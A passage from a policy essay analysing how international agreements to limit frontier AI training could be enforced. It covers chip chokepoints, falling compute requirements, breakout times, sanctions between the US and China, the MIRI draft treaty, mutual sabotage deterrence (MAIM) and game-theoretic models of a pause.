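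The main barrier to breaking an agreement is getting chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced ones. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on these chips. Three companies make the fast memory the chips need: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. A state with no chips can't easily get around these suppliers, because nobody can yet build an advanced chip factory in secret.

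Even China struggles to replace foreign chip suppliers. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% as much by 2028 if it has no foreign memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China made for it in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

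So two states could clearly break an agreement in a way that matters today. A few others might manage it by commandeering foreign-owned machines.

### How long the list stays short

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. *The Price of Progress* (2025) had estimated a five- to tenfold fall each year.

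These are the costs of running a trained model. An agreement that caps training depends more on how fast developers are reducing the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, and estimates of that rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold. The highest comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures the decline in the computing power later developers need to match an ability that someone else has already reached.

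The next table starts from a model that needs 290,000 H100s for 100 days.

| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Years until 10,000 H100s are enough | Years until 1,000 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4.9 | 8.2 |
| 6-fold | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| 60-fold | 0.8 | 1.4 |

The faster rates may not apply to small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many of the measured gains come from training at larger scale, so a country with 1,000 chips might benefit little from them. An agreement could also restrict research that reduces the compute needed for training. Barnett favors this, partly because he thinks such discoveries are almost impossible to reverse.

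Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the computing power needed for a violation falls, more actors can commit one, and that finding hidden sites will be the first part of enforcement to fail. Satellites can usually spot a site with 10,000 H100s because it draws about ten megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. A site with 1,000 H100s has the same sort of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and a hundred fit in a shipping container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data center above ten megawatts but none below. Koopmanschap and Barten note that their 10,000-chip figure rests on a single open analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

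The list of states able to break an agreement could also grow suddenly. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If someone stole or published a dangerous model, dozens of states could use it without training their own.

### What a longer list does for deterrence

The more states that could violate an agreement, the more chances an enforcer has to use its reputation. In the example at the start, each chance was worth $10 billion, so deterring two other capable states would be worth $20 billion, too little to justify sanctions with a net cost of $70 billion. But if another ten states will be able to violate the agreement in five years, and the enforcer discounts the future by 10% a year, deterring them is worth a further $62 billion today. The total of $82 billion would justify the sanctions.

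An enforcer should therefore count the states that will be able to break the agreement later as well as those that can now. The need to deter those later states is probably the best argument for exemplary enforcement, and it gets stronger the faster costs fall.

Punishing China or the United States for breaking an AI agreement may do little to deter states that later become able to break it. Those states would mostly be middle powers, which are easier to punish than a superpower, so they may already expect an enforcer to punish them. The punishment of another middle power would also be more relevant to them.

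The other weakness is that newcomers need smaller sites, which are harder to find. If a state would gain half as much from a violation as it would lose from punishment, it complies only when it expects to be punished at least half the time. An enforcer that detects 40% of violations can't deter that state, even if it punishes every one it finds. Exemplary enforcement would work best after the list of potential violators has grown but before violations become too small to detect. If the smallest detectable site has about 10,000 chips, the table implies that this period ends within five years at the slowest rate and within ten months at the fastest. A ban on efficiency research would extend it.

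### Months to build, weeks to train

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how much warning members would have if a state outside the agreement got enough chips and began building a data center. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt site is 12 months, and the fastest completed frontier data center took about four months. Finke therefore suggests that members give four months' notice before leaving.

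xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its Colossus data center in 122 days, but one to two years is more typical, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Colossus also needs only around 300 megawatts. For a one-gigawatt site, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a build time of 2.1 years, and GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range from just over one year to about 3.6. An enforcer watching a newcomer would therefore usually have more than a year before the site was finished.

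The two leading states could break an agreement without building anything. It would probably let them keep their data centers for running existing models, and they could switch these to forbidden training. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. On the same assumptions as before, it could perform 10²⁷ calculations in about 19 days. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of that capacity, so it would need about nine months. China could go faster by linking several sites. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) counts three Chinese sites among the 60 largest in the world.

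Construction schedules are therefore a good guide to breakout time only for newcomers. If the United States broke the agreement, an enforcer might have less than three weeks to detect the training run, agree on a response and make it work, unless inspectors or locks on the chips were already in place.

### Whether a lead would last

Finke assumes that American models stay around seven months ahead of Chinese ones, as they have been recently. That lead has not been decisive so far, but it could become so if AI systems took over AI research, because the leader would then pull away faster.

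AI companies are racing to automate AI research, which Barnett warns may lead directly to catastrophically dangerous models. Automation would also weaken any ban on efficiency research, since restrictions on human researchers do little to stop research by machines.

Automating part of the work may not speed up the whole by much if experiments still have to wait for chips. Epoch AI's index of model ability, which combines many tests, has risen by a steady 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a year for earlier kinds of model. Progress therefore sped up, but the index shows no further acceleration since then. The index covers only models that outsiders can test, so it would be late to show an acceleration inside a company.

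If AI tripled the leader's speed and the follower gained the same advantage seven months later, the leader would by then have made as much progress as it would have made in 21 months at the old rate. The follower would still be seven months behind on the calendar, but the gap between their systems would be much larger. We can only guess whether that gap would let the leader disarm a nuclear rival or dominate its economy, because nobody has evidence from a comparable case.

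The argument for a decisive lead depends largely on chips. A follower with a seventh of the leader's computing power may not get the same boost from automated research, since AI systems doing research need chips both to run and to carry out experiments. A completed violation would also be hard to reverse. Barnett calls verifiable deletion of a trained model an unsolved problem, because a developer can copy the model so easily that no other state could be sure every copy was gone.

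A rival could also catch up by copying. If it stole the model, it would skip the training altogether, and the 60-fold estimate suggests that a known ability can become much cheaper to match within a year. The leader would have to use its advantage before then, against a nuclear-armed opponent that could see what was happening. China may not be seeking this kind of lead. Kyle Chan told a committee of the US Congress in April 2026 that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) is not the goal of Chinese policymakers (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*). They could change their minds if they thought the United States was about to develop it first.

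Whether a violation would be decisive therefore depends on which state commits it. If China broke the agreement and the United States found out in time, American companies could resume work with about seven times China's computing power. If the United States broke it, China would have a much harder time catching up. A decisive violation therefore seems more likely to come from the United States, which would also be the hardest state to punish.

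### Sanctioning the United States

China would be the obvious state to enforce the agreement against an American violation, and its strongest means of pressure is its supply of minerals. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* that more than 5% of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers comes from China, which has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors. Withholding these minerals would hurt the United States, but Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the chip supply, so it would have more to fear if the dispute spread to chips.

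Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could do more damage together than China could alone, by refusing to make or sell the parts of American AI chips. It's hard to imagine them doing so, because Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection, the Netherlands is an American ally in NATO, and the most advanced machines from the Dutch company ASML use light sources made in California.

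An embargo would also act slowly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, about 60% of the world's stock is always less than a year old, so a state that could buy no new chips would lose about 60% of its share within a year. The United States' share would fall from around 72% to 29%. American companies would still have every chip they already owned, though, and a forbidden run might need those for less than a month.

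### Sanctioning China

In 2025, the United States and China tested each other's tolerance in a dispute over tariffs and technology. In April, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. This affected carmakers within weeks, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May because it was short of magnets. The United States blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier export rules, and in May it restricted exports of chip-design software.

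By July the United States had lifted the software restrictions and agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the chip decision to the talks on magnets. American officials had previously said that chip controls were a national security matter and not negotiable.

The second round was shorter. On 29 September the Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms on its blacklists. Ten days later China announced much wider rare-earth controls that covered even foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese material. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. On 30 October he met Xi in South Korea, and both governments agreed to suspend their new measures for a year.

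China made the United States retreat from technology restrictions twice in six months, so Chinese leaders considering a violation might expect sanctions over AI to collapse as soon as American factories ran short of magnets. But the measures in dispute were bargaining chips in a trade war, and Nvidia was lobbying to sell the H20 anyway. The American government had much less at stake than it would if it thought China was about to gain a decisive lead. The episode is therefore good evidence of the harm the United States would suffer from sanctioning China, but weaker evidence of how much harm it would accept to stop a dangerous training run.

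A newer American measure suggests that fear of retaliation has limits. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips in foreign data centers without importing them. A US rule requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in November 2026. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Refusing those licenses would put pressure on Chinese developers at little direct cost to the United States beyond lost business for cloud companies and chipmakers. By early December the rule had been in force for barely two weeks, too short to judge how China would respond.

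Chip sales could also serve as a reward for compliance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. But China would keep the chips if it later broke the agreement. Renting China computing power abroad would be safer, since the enforcer could cut off access.

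### Sanctioning a smaller state

A smaller state that buys its chips is much easier to punish. The United Arab Emirates, for example, is building large data centers with American chips that it can import only under American licenses. The United States could stop the supply, though it would lose some sales and investment. Such states resemble the dependent ones in Miller's study of nuclear sanctions. Punishing one would rarely count as exemplary enforcement, because the enforcer would give up so little.

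Some smaller states matter more as helpers than as violators. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. An enforcer would have to decide whether a government that failed to stop such smuggling had broken the agreement.

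Smaller states that make chips, or the machines for making them, are harder to punish by cutting off trade. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so an enforcer that cut off trade with Taiwan would lose its own supply. Even very simple chips can give a state this protection. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes cheap chips for cars, saying it feared the company's technology would leave Europe. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, where the company finishes most of its chips, and within weeks carmakers on several continents were running short. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

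## What proposed AI agreements rely on to deter violations

Published proposals for limiting frontier AI rarely mention punishing one violator to deter the next. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty whose members would stop a violation before it succeeded. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) predicts that rival powers will do this even without a treaty. Other proposals rely on trade penalties, on the threat to resume development, or on a violator's wish to be trusted afterwards.

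| Proposal | What a violator would expect | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Sanctions if there is time, then forcible disruption | Direct penalty, then denial |
| Coalition of middle powers | Trade penalties that grow with each breach | Direct penalty |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Sabotage of the project by a rival | Denial |
| Aarne and Petrie; Gan | The other side resumes development | Reciprocal abandonment |
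| Finke | Other states stop trusting its promises | Reputation for compliance |

Most of the technical work concerns denial. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the verification and control measures in eight proposals, leaving penalties aside. Seven of the eight would put inspectors at AI sites, and four include switches that can disable chips. If monitoring leaves doubts, the operator of a site can cut the power to all its chips from one place, but only while the operator cooperates. A government that expels the inspectors by force also controls the power supply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for detecting secret violations don't prevent open ones.

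### The draft agreement from MIRI

Scher's team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and keep any cluster of more than 16 H100 chips at a monitored site.

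That limit is a thousandth of the 10²⁷ calculations a state might need to surpass today's best models, so a first breach would probably not be decisive. But a large state with a data center as big as the largest known one could cross the limit in under half an hour and reach 10²⁷ calculations in about 19 days.

The draft sets short deadlines for this reason. A government accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council then orders an inspection, the government must admit inspectors within 24 hours. Even if the Council decides at once, these steps could use up six of the 19 days.

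An inspection of this kind also needs the Council's consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Baruch wanted to abolish the veto to avoid this problem. Article XII of the MIRI draft instead lets any member with credible evidence of a project aimed at superintelligence take "Protective Actions" by itself, which the Council reviews. A related draft treaty has an almost identical article.

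Enforcement would normally start with milder measures. Under Article XI, the Council can order more monitoring, demand that the violator give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. Article XII lists trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council as steps to try before Protective Actions, though members can skip these steps in an emergency. Protective Actions include cyber operations, chip seizures and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware.

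Article XII leaves almost no room for enforcement meant to make an example of a violator. Each action must be necessary and proportionate to stopping the project, and the state taking it must announce what would lead it to stop. That state must end the action once the threat is gone, and it can't use the action to change the violator's government or take its territory. A state that kept attacking to frighten others would itself break the agreement. These limits do provide the kind of assurance that made people more willing to give in when Cebul and colleagues surveyed them. Sanctions under Article XI are less restricted, because the Council may also use them to reprimand a violator.

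The enforcer's main risk in taking a Protective Action would be retaliation. To reduce this risk, the draft has members promise not to take reprisals for a measured action. But a government that has already broken its promise not to build superintelligence has little reason to keep this one.

Scher's team doesn't expect members to need an earlier example. They think leaders who understand the danger will be willing to stop a rogue project, including by limited military force, and they put the threat in writing to make the consequences clear. In chain-store game terms, they expect enforcers to be tough. Barnett argues both sides: leaders might be unwilling to commit to using force, but leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules.

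The second argument is reasonable, but it assumes that governments join out of fear of the technology. A government might instead join to slow a rival, or because an ally asked it to. Potential violators would have trouble telling these motives apart, so the prior could be well below 100% even among signatories.

The draft's historical precedents provide little evidence about deterring the strongest violators. They include the American bombing of Iraq in 1998, a cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. North Korea, the draft's example of a state that left a treaty and kept its weapons, faced sanctions but no attack.

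### States that stay outside or leave

In a separate article on states that refuse to join, MIRI proposes rewards as well as penalties. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters, and poor members would also get technical help. Outsiders would lose access to advanced chips, and members would ban imports of their AI services. Most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States or China, so those two powers could punish them with little harm to themselves if they acted together. This resembles the leverage that worked in Miller's study of nuclear sanctions, and the threat would be credible even without an earlier example of punishment.

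MIRI also says the agreement could collapse if members learn that an outsider is racing toward superintelligence and aren't sure they can stop it. Members with their own chips may then leave the agreement and join the race. A weak response could therefore matter even if no new state became able to break the agreement, because the remaining members are potential violators.

Leaving the agreement would bring little relief from enforcement. A member could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to remove or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other members could still take Protective Actions against it afterwards. The INF Treaty, by contrast, ended with a withdrawal that freed both countries from their limits. Under this agreement, a withdrawing superpower would have to give up its AI hardware voluntarily, just when it had decided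 that the agreement threatened its supreme interests.

The draft also mentions the option of switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters. If the switches worked, using them would be faster and cheaper than an embargo. But a country that had secretly disabled the switches on its own chips could shut off its rival's chips just before starting a forbidden run.

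Scher's team considered a stricter design in which members would destroy their AI chips and the factories that make them. A violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild. The team chose to let members keep the chips so that people could continue using existing AI, although they admit this could leave other states little time to respond to a violation.

### A coalition of middle powers

Under another proposal, which doesn't assume that either superpower will cooperate at first, middle powers would form a coalition and restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with countries outside it. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of the world's population. As a country crossed a series of red lines in AI research, the members would move together from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes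 and finally full economic isolation. In extreme cases, they would claim a right to act in self-defense before an attack.

Enforcement would be expensive because the targets could include the United States and China. A coalition of the minimum size would have a smaller economy than the United States alone. Members would share the losses from retaliation, but a superpower could offer one of them an exemption in return for defecting. If ten members each independently had a 95% chance of refusing such an offer, the chance that all ten would refuse is only 60%. One suggested remedy is a very heavy penalty for members who defect, but the coalition would then have to punish some of its own members during a trade war with a superpower.

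Setting the penalties in advance removes some doubt about what the coalition intends to do, but not about whether its members will follow through. An earlier example of enforcement is therefore more valuable here than under the other proposals. If the members imposed the first, mild penalties together and kept them in place despite threats, a superpower would have better reason to expect the harsher ones.

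The proposal's designers concede that even full economic isolation might not stop a superpower that thought superintelligence was within reach, since it would accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory. In the Kreps-Wilson model, this is the case where b is above 1, and no reputation for imposing sanctions can deter it. The coalition would have to deter the superpower earlier, while it still cared more about trade than about winning.

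### Threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls its form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It argues that a state whose rival gained much more powerful AI could be dominated by that rival, or by an AI that the rival failed to control. The threatened state would therefore disable the rival's project before that happened, and states that expect this should hesitate to start such a project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that mutual threats of sabotage may be the default outcome if governments agree on nothing else. These threats would be stable only if each side could see and disrupt the other's projects.

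In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the proposal, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja (2025) give fully automated AI research as an example of a point at which sabotage would be justified. They say most projections put superintelligence months to years after that point, which would leave rivals time to act. David Abecassis, who also worked on the MIRI draft, thinks it could take only days or weeks.

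Sabotage is supposed to serve the saboteur's own interest whether or not anyone else is watching, so in principle the threat of it can deter without an earlier example. Hendrycks and Khoja still want states to signal in advance when they would act, and to start with milder interventions that show a willingness to go further. These steps would build a reputation for resolve with the same violator before its project succeeded.

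They also argue that the threat works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. This may be true for a single project, but anonymous sabotage can't give any particular government a reputation for stopping such projects. Other states can learn from it only that these projects tend to fail.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a policy research organization, raised an objection that resembles Iklé's point about restoration. They note that a state loses its project whether it halts voluntarily or suffers sabotage, so it may as well try. Suppose superintelligence is worth $1 trillion to a government and the attempt costs $200 billion. If sabotage stops 70% of attempts, the expected payoff is $300 billion, which exceeds the cost, so the government goes ahead. Sabotage would have to stop more than 80% of attempts to deter it.

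Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if the rival races anyway. The rival would have to spend money protecting its project, leaving less for research, and might choose less dangerous methods. In the example, if protection cost another $150 billion and didn't work, stopping 70% of attempts would be enough. But if the protection cut the success rate of sabotage to 50%, the government would again expect to gain by racing.

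### Sabotaging a nuclear-armed state

Sabotaging a rival's project to stop it is a form of denial, but it may start a fight that would do the enforcer unacceptable harm. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that other threats could deter the sabotage. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would therefore risk nuclear war by attacking an American AI project, and its leaders might prefer to risk American domination.

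The choice to sabotage depends on how the danger of a rival's dominance compares with the danger of war. Suppose an American project would have a 30% chance of giving the United States permanent dominance, and Chinese sabotage would lower that chance by 15 percentage points but carry a 5% risk of nuclear war. Sabotage would make sense to China's leaders only if they thought nuclear war was less than three times as bad as permanent American dominance. The case for sabotage would be weaker if they doubted that the project would lead to dominance at all.

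Wildeford and Delaney think such doubt is likely. The country in second place might stay only months behind, or steal the leading model, and its nuclear weapons might survive any new form of attack. They also think no moment in AI development would be as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. A country could advance in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. Governments currently regard training a model as normal and bombing a data center as outrageous, so a saboteur would find it hard to justify striking first.

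Hendrycks and Khoja answer several of these points. They say that comparing MAIM to nuclear deterrence misleads critics, because MAIM doesn't depend on surviving an attack and retaliating. They compare it instead to American action against Iran's nuclear program. They expect governments to change what they count as aggression as they come to understand superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise red line, since the United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks on its power grid would bring a nuclear response.

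These replies are strongest on red lines and weakest on nuclear retaliation. The Iranian case again involves a state without nuclear weapons, so it doesn't show that a government would do the same to China or the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the danger of escalation comes from racing to build superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts their proposal. That may be right, but it doesn't make a particular threat of sabotage more credible.

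Poor information is another danger. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes how a government might mistake an ordinary cloud computing project for a rush to build superintelligence, or miss a real one. Chips and data centers are the easiest things to monitor, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that owed much to better algorithms.

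False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. If 5% of a rival's large projects broke the rules, and analysts flagged 90% of those and 10% of the rest, only about a third of the flagged projects would be violations. A state that expected sabotage even when it complied would have less reason to comply.

Writers also disagree about how much force an agreement needs. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by air strike. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) replies that once leaders understand how dangerous a race is for everyone, the prospect of conflict may be enough to enforce a treaty. Deterrence would then not require an earlier example of enforcement, but potential violators would have to believe that others would fight. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that threats of sabotage could slow AI development and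 give researchers more time. It predicts that the effect would be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms would make projects harder to stop, and warns that escalation could follow.

Some RAND researchers would prefer to reduce what a state could gain by winning. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry and propose deterring conflict through greater resilience. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also favors resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurance, over threats of preventive war. If resilience kept a violation from being decisive, the injured side could still impose penalties afterwards, and a reputation for imposing them would regain some value. But a state that felt able to survive its rival's success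 might also be less willing to make sacrifices to prevent it.

### A reputation for keeping promises

Finke considers an agreement between China and the members of NATO in which no country can switch off another's AI infrastructure. The great powers would then face only minor material penalties for a violation, so their main reason to comply would be to protect their reputations. Finke treats this as the pessimistic case and would prefer an agreement with technical means of enforcement.

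This is the potential violator's reputation for keeping promises, not the enforcer's reputation for resolve. Other governments can damage it without accepting a $70 billion loss, by refusing to rely on the violator's word in later deals.

Having few potential violators doesn't weaken reputation-based deterrence, because a violator's reputation matters to every state that might make an agreement with it. Even if only one country could break the AI agreement, it would want to keep the trust of its dozens of trading partners and allies.

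Reputation is a weaker deterrent when a violation could be decisive. Suppose other states' distrust would cost a violator $50 billion a year in lost cooperation. At a 10% annual discount rate, that loss is worth $500 billion today, enough to deter a violation worth $300 billion but not one worth $1 trillion. A country whose AI made foreign trade unimportant would lose much less than $500 billion. Finke says that reputation is especially valuable if states with and without advanced AI continue to gain from trading with each other, but that this is uncertain.

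Smaller countries that depend on American protection or Chinese trade may keep making deals with a government they no longer trust, because refusing would hurt them more. The reputational penalty also depends on other states agreeing that a violation took place. In the INF dispute, each side accused the other of a violation.

A state can also protect its reputation by announcing its withdrawal, waiting for the notice period to end, and then resuming development without breaking the agreement. Finke suggests a notice period of four months, which is shorter than those in most of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites. Leaving legally can still cause resentment, and the UN doesn't recognize North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT as legitimate. But a major power that objected to the limits would probably lose less trust by leaving openly than by cheating in secret.

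### Models of restarting the race

Abandoning an agreement after the other side violates it is easier than starting a trade war or launching an air strike, because the injured side only has to resume its own AI development. Aarne and Petrie would support this threat with hardware that detects violations quickly. Gan's model of a pause relies on the same threat, and Gan compares the result with Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about AI. Under Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause development in 2035 when AI matched top human experts, and restart in 2040.

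As computing power grows during the pause, the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance becomes more expensive, until its cost exceeds what one of the countries gains from cooperating.

| Version of the model | Last month in which both countries would keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| Main example | 19 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 32 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never viable |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 11 |
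| Both countries commit to matched, verified safety research | 25 or 26 |

None of these versions comes close to the five-year pause in Plan A. The figures in months depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, so they aren't forecasts, but they show how sensitive the agreement is to the cost of monitoring. The agreement is also harder to sustain between similar rivals. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. With the main example's other numbers, deterring it would cost more than the countries would pay, even at the start.

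Even when the agreement is viable, the game can still end with both countries racing, because each has reason to race if it expects the other to. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also uses game theory to question the common assumption that a moratorium on superintelligence would be against a country's own interest. If compliance is in a country's interest anyway, the agreement relies less on deterrence.

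A threat to restart AI development is less credible from a government that fears superintelligence. Such a government has more reason to disable a violator's project, which is the threat in MIRI's draft. An agreement among governments that joined out of fear would therefore need some way to stop a violator.

Gan's game covers one round of decisions between two countries. It has no punishment after a successful violation and no later challenger who could learn from how the first was treated. Any deterrence in the model comes from the prospect of detection and a restarted race, not from a reputation for resolve.
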